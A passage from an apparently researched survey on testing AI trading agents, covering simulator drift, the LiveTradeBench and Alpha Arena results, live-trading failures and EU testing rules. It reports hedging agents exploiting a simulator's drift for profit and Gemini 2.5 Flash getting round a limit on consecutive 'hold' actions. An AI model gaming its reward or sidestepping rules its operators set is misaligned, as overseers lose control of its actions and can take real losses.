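Some agents could first experiment on a copy of the market with different random numbers. In 24 new markets, this lowered the average regret of the one model with complete results from 8.9 to 3.8. The bootstrap 95% interval for the reduction is 1.0 to 9.5, but a second test that doesn't use the bootstrap gives a two-sided p-value of 0.075. A placebo group, which received the results of an experiment on an unrelated market, had a regret of 6.5. This isn't clearly different from either 8.9 or 3.8, so it is uncertain how much the agent learned from its own experiments.

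A trading agent could be tested the same way, by simulating "sell now", "sell half" and "hold" from the same moment of the same crash. This would separate the quality of the decision from luck in how prices moved, but only for crashes that work the way Lu and colleagues built them.

### When the agent learns the simulator's mistakes

The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that agents can fail badly on new data if they have learned to exploit a simulator's quirks. The best-documented quirk is drift, the average direction of prices.

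If a generator learns from ten years of data on a stock with an annual volatility of 20%, the standard error of the stock's average annual return is 20% / √10 = 6.3%. The generator may well produce paths whose average annual return is 6 percentage points too high. An agent that trains on 100,000 of these paths learns to treat the excess return as dependable, and training on more paths reinforces the error because they all come from the same generator.

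Researchers found the problem in agents meant to hedge options, a task with no need for bets on the market's direction. *Risk-Neutral Market Simulation* (2022) explains that such an agent adds a second position, unrelated to the options it should protect, purely to collect the simulated profit. *Multi-Asset Spot and Option Market Simulation* (2021) removes the drift by drawing each log return from

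$$r_{t+1}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(-\tfrac12\nu_t^2,\ \nu_t^2\right)$$

where $\nu_t$ is the current volatility. The average of $e^{r}$ is then $e^{-\nu^2/2+\nu^2/2}=1$, so the expected price tomorrow equals the price today.

*Deep Hedging* (2021) weights each simulated path so that no strategy has an expected profit. As a check, it trains two identical networks on the same 100,000 paths, one with these path weights and one without. The gains of the network trained with them centre on zero.

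An agent that chooses investments can't train only on simulated price paths without drift, because no strategy can make money on them on average. That also makes these paths a good control. If an agent makes an average profit over thousands of them, it is probably exploiting a programming error, such as a state that includes the next price.

Removing the drift leaves other quirks, such as the continuing trends in TradeArena or the pull towards the script in FORESIGHT-9. A tester can look for these by repeating the comparison in a market built on different principles. If the agents' ranking changes, the original ranking depended on the simulator. A more direct check is to rank a dozen simple strategies in the simulator and again on real prices that weren't used to build it. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test within their artificial market, where a simplified version and the full one led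 to the same choice of intervention in 47 of 48 cases.

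## Live and paper trading

A researcher can test an agent on data that can't have influenced its design by finishing the agent and then waiting for new prices. In paper trading, the agent receives live prices and a program carries out its orders in a simulated account. In live trading, the orders go to an exchange and use real money.

Future prices can't leak into the agent in live or paper trading, because they don't exist yet. Both designs also avoid survivorship bias, since the researcher has to choose the assets before anyone knows which will fail. But a paper-trading program has to assume what price each order would get, while a real exchange charges fees and may fill an order late, in part, at a worse price or not at all. Live trading includes these effects, but a small account won't show how far a large one would move the market.

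The drawback is that these tests run in real time, so a two-month test usually covers one market regime and nobody can repeat it. Paper trading helps a little because simulated orders don't compete with each other, so a researcher can run 100 seeds and several baselines on the same live prices. This measures how much results vary with the training seed, but all 100 agents still face the same two months of market conditions.

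Selection can bias live records too. Someone who starts 20 accounts and publishes only the best one has the same problem as someone who runs 20 backtests and publishes the best. Announcing the agents, baselines and end date in advance helps.

### LiveTradeBench: 21 models in two markets

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language-model agents, not RL agents, in paper trading over 50 trading days from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each agent received prices, news and its own recent history, then chose portfolio weights. One account could hold 15 large US stocks and cash. The other traded ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a US recession in 2025. The price of a contract reflects the event's probability.

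Six of the 21, with their ranks by Sharpe ratio:

| Model | Stocks: return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Polymarket: return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | 2.64 (1st) | 1.9% | −33.7% | −1.74 (13th) | 38.0% |
| GPT-o3 | 6.0% | 2.57 (2nd) | 2.3% | −54.8% | −3.68 (20th) | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.2% | 2.18 (4th) | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.43 (3rd) | 7.5% |
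| Grok-4 | 4.3% | 1.75 (6th) | 1.9% | 7.4% | 1.01 (2nd) | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.6% | 1.45 (10th) | 2.7% | 20.5% | 2.38 (1st) | 10.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.8% | 0.60 (21st) | 2.3% | −57.6% | −1.81 (14th) | 72.1% |

Every model made money on stocks, but the S&P 500 rose about 5.3% between the same two dates, and only two models clearly beat that. The results include neither a buy-and-hold strategy nor an equal-weight portfolio of the 15 stocks. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 models lost money, and four lost more than half of their money.

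The ranks in the two markets are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. Yu and colleagues conclude that success in one market doesn't imply success in the other. That may be true, but the data are too noisy to show it. A Sharpe ratio from 50 days has a standard error of about 2.3, while the ratios on stocks span only 0.60 to 2.64. Even for two agents whose daily returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their ratios has a standard error of about 1. On Polymarket, the 21 ratios have a standard deviation of 1.8, which luck alone could produce. If the ranks within each market are mostly due to luck, they will look unrelated even if some models are better at both.

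The same goes for the finding that general ability doesn't help. The rank correlation between a model's return and its score on LMArena, a popular ranking of chatbots, was 0.05 on stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket. Neither is statistically significant, since with 21 models a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.43.

The drawdowns on stocks, between 1.8% and 3.5%, were due in large part to 10 October, when Tesla fell more than 5%, Amazon and NVIDIA fell more than 4%, and every agent lost money. The S&P 500's largest fall in the period was 3.0%, ending that day. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least on 10 October because it held a lot of cash, but its maximum drawdown over the whole test was the fifth deepest of the 21.

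To check whether the agents were just guessing, Yu and colleagues also recalculated each return as if the account had held its positions from a few days earlier. If the choices are random, a delay shouldn't matter. On Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about two percentage points. On stocks, a two-day delay raised the average return by 0.03 points, so I see little support there for their conclusion that the agents used current information. The test takes little effort and would work just as well for an RL agent.

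The benchmark's equation for the account's value deducts no fees, and the benchmark doesn't model how orders get filled. These omissions hardly matter for small trades in Apple shares, but they do matter for Polymarket contracts, many of which have wide gaps between buying and selling prices.

### Alpha Arena: real money and high leverage

Nof1, a US research lab, used real money in a contest called Alpha Arena. In Season 1, six language models each received $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies for 17 days from 18 October 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the lab chose real money because paper trading can't reproduce the full set of execution problems, and because outsiders can check every trade on the contest's exchange.

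The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rise or fall with leverage. At a leverage of 20, $1,000 of the trader's own money supports a $20,000 position. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model new market and account data and forwarded its decision to the exchange.

Published final results disagree. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives returns, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists balances that Nof1's founder shared:

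| Model | Return (Sina) | Return from the balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. The two lists rank different models fourth, though they may come from different times.

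Neither list includes drawdowns, but other figures give lower bounds for them. An example from Nof1 shows Claude's account at 12,296 dollars on 20 October, its third day. If the account ended at Sina's figure of about 6,920 dollars, its maximum drawdown was at least 44%. According to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, DeepSeek led at one point with a gain of 46%, while GPT-5 was down 75%. DeepSeek then fell by at least 28% from that level and finished second. GPT-5's maximum drawdown was at least 75%, which is larger than its final loss.

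One of Claude's trades shows why the ranking moved so much. On 19 October it bought Bitcoin futures worth 67,000 dollars, about 6.5 times the value of its account. The price rose 2.8% to the preset target, and the account gained 18%. If the price had fallen 1.5% first, a stop-loss would have closed the trade and the account would have lost 10%. The program consulted the model 443 times while the trade was open, and the model kept the position each time, so those 443 decisions amount to a single bet.

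Trading costs hurt the models that traded most. Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made 43. In early trial runs, fees dominated the results until Nof1 changed the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades, so the contest is partly a test of Nof1's prompt. The contest also doesn't compare the models' returns with those from holding Bitcoin over the same 17 days.

Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to early December 2025, was a better experiment. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Each model traded in four modes, with 10,000 dollars in each. One mode had no extra rules, one enforced strict stop-losses, one showed the models their rivals' balances, and one lifted the limit on leverage.

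Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and all 32 together lost about a third of their capital. Grok 4.20 did best, returning 34.6% in the mode that showed rivals' balances and 12.1% across all four modes. Its other three accounts therefore averaged about 4.6%. The 34.6% return is the best of 32 results, so it should be discounted like the best of 32 backtests. Qwen, which won Season 1 with few trades, made 1,418 trades in one account this time. Sina reports that Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026.

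Other contests had similar results. Of the 11 that Flat Circle compares, only two had a positive median return, according to Sina. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* tested language-model agents on live foreign-exchange markets, where returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. Neither trading more often nor taking more risk reliably brought higher returns.

### Few public records of RL agents

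All these agents are language models. Few live or paper-trading results for RL agents are public. Sun, Gort, Lin, Go and their colleagues all used recorded prices, and firms that trade with RL have little reason to publish their results.

*FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises three contests held from 2023 to 2025, with tasks in stock trading, cryptocurrency trading, order execution and the use of signals from language models. The organisers aimed to give participants the same tasks, data and environments, which makes results comparable. To make the tests live as well, they would have to collect the finished agents first and then score them on later prices.

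An RL agent is easier to test in live or paper trading than a language model. Its policy is a fixed file that takes little compute to run, whereas a company may change or withdraw a language model during the test.

### What a two-month record can show

An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of trading has a standard error of about 2.4. Over that period, an agent with no skill has about a one-in-five chance of a measured ratio above 2, and an agent with a true ratio of 1, which would be very good, has about a one-in-three chance of losing money.

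Comparing the agent with an equal-weight portfolio on the same live prices is again more precise. At a correlation of 0.97 between the two, the standard error is about 0.6, which is still too large to detect an advantage of 0.5.

Drawdown is no more informative, and drawdown in live trading isn't comparable with drawdown in a longer backtest. For a portfolio with 20% annual volatility and no drift, the expected maximum drawdown over two months is only about 10%. If crashes begin once every ten years on average, the chance that one begins during a two-month test is less than 2%.

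A short live test can measure trading costs well. If the gap between the expected and actual price has a standard deviation of 0.2% across trades, the average gap over 400 trades has a standard error of only 0.01%. This measurement would be valuable because backtest results can depend heavily on the assumed trading cost, as Xue's did.

The researcher can then backtest the same frozen policy on the same two months. The market is the same in both runs, so any difference in return comes from fills, delays, fees or software errors. I trust this comparison more than the live profit.

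### Rejected orders, outages and shut-off switches

A live trading system has to handle failed orders and missing data, which do not occur in a backtest. Suppose an agent holds 80% in stocks and tries to cut this to 30% as the market falls, but the exchange rejects the order. If the program records the planned 30% instead of the actual 80%, the agent will base its next decision on the wrong holdings. Checking the holdings with the broker prevents this error, but the policy may still not have been trained on failed orders.

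Nof1 ran into several such problems with language models. When its prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompts explicitly stated the order. An RL policy is no safer, since its network would process a reversed list without warning.

In another trial, a rule allowed at most three "hold" actions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around this by issuing a change of trading plan and then holding again. Limits are therefore safer in the program that handles the orders, where the agent can't reinterpret them, than in the agent's instructions or reward.

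In paper trading, testers can cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. They can cut off the data feed, reject some orders, delay others, and check whether the position limits still hold. They can also press the shut-off switch while the agent has open positions.

A test without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. After 42 trading days without an outage, the true outage rate could still be as high as 7% of days, or about 17 days a year. Errors in individual orders are easier to rule out, because 3,000 correct orders put the error rate below about 0.1% if errors don't cluster. But they probably do cluster on volatile days, when they cost the most.

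### What EU rules require before deployment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets testing rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Before deployment, a firm has to:

- test, separately from its live systems, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets;
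- check that it interacts correctly with the exchange's order matching and data;
- set limits on the number of instruments and exchanges, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders;
- get approval from a person whom senior management has designated.

An algorithm that only suggests investments is exempt from the testing rules if people then place the orders by hand.

Once the algorithm is running, the firm's systems must block orders with extreme prices or sizes. They must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on. Alerts about unusual activity must appear within five seconds. At least once a year, the firm tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, which checks computing capacity rather than how the strategy would trade in a replay of March 2020.

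The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders doesn't close the agent's existing positions, so a leveraged portfolio can keep losing money afterwards. The regulation separately requires arrangements for managing those positions.

None of these rules sets a minimum Sharpe ratio or a maximum drawdown. Firms must set their own limits on market risk, but the rules mainly protect the market from the algorithm and don't require it to make money.

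ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, applies these rules to AI in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested material change. This poses a difficulty for a method like FinPILOT, which adjusts its policy every day. ESMA also wants algorithms to be explainable, the one quality for which PRUDEX-Compass had no measures.

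ESMA distinguishes limits that a trader can override after a warning ("soft blocks") from limits that the trader can't override ("hard blocks"). Hard blocks are mandatory. Splitting a large order into small ones shouldn't get around them, so firms have to check the total as well as each piece.

### Practitioners in late 2026

People in the industry were cautious about giving agents authority to trade. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported in November that human traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded from his own contest that handing money entirely to a language model doesn't work yet.

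Much of the concern is about supervision. In *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, Mannix (2026) argues that risk managers need a more adversarial approach because generative AI is inherently uncertain. In *Who’s counting the agent army?*, Wong (2026) warns that agents are growing faster than the controls to manage them. Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* advises pension funds and other asset owners to find out what a manager's agents can do, who watches them and whether the kill switch works.

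These warnings mostly concern language-model agents, which can use tools and take many kinds of action. An RL agent that only outputs portfolio weights has fewer ways to misbehave, but it can still lose money quickly if nothing limits its positions. Some brokers aren't waiting: Robinhood already lets its customers trade through AI agents, according to harbourfrontquant, in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*
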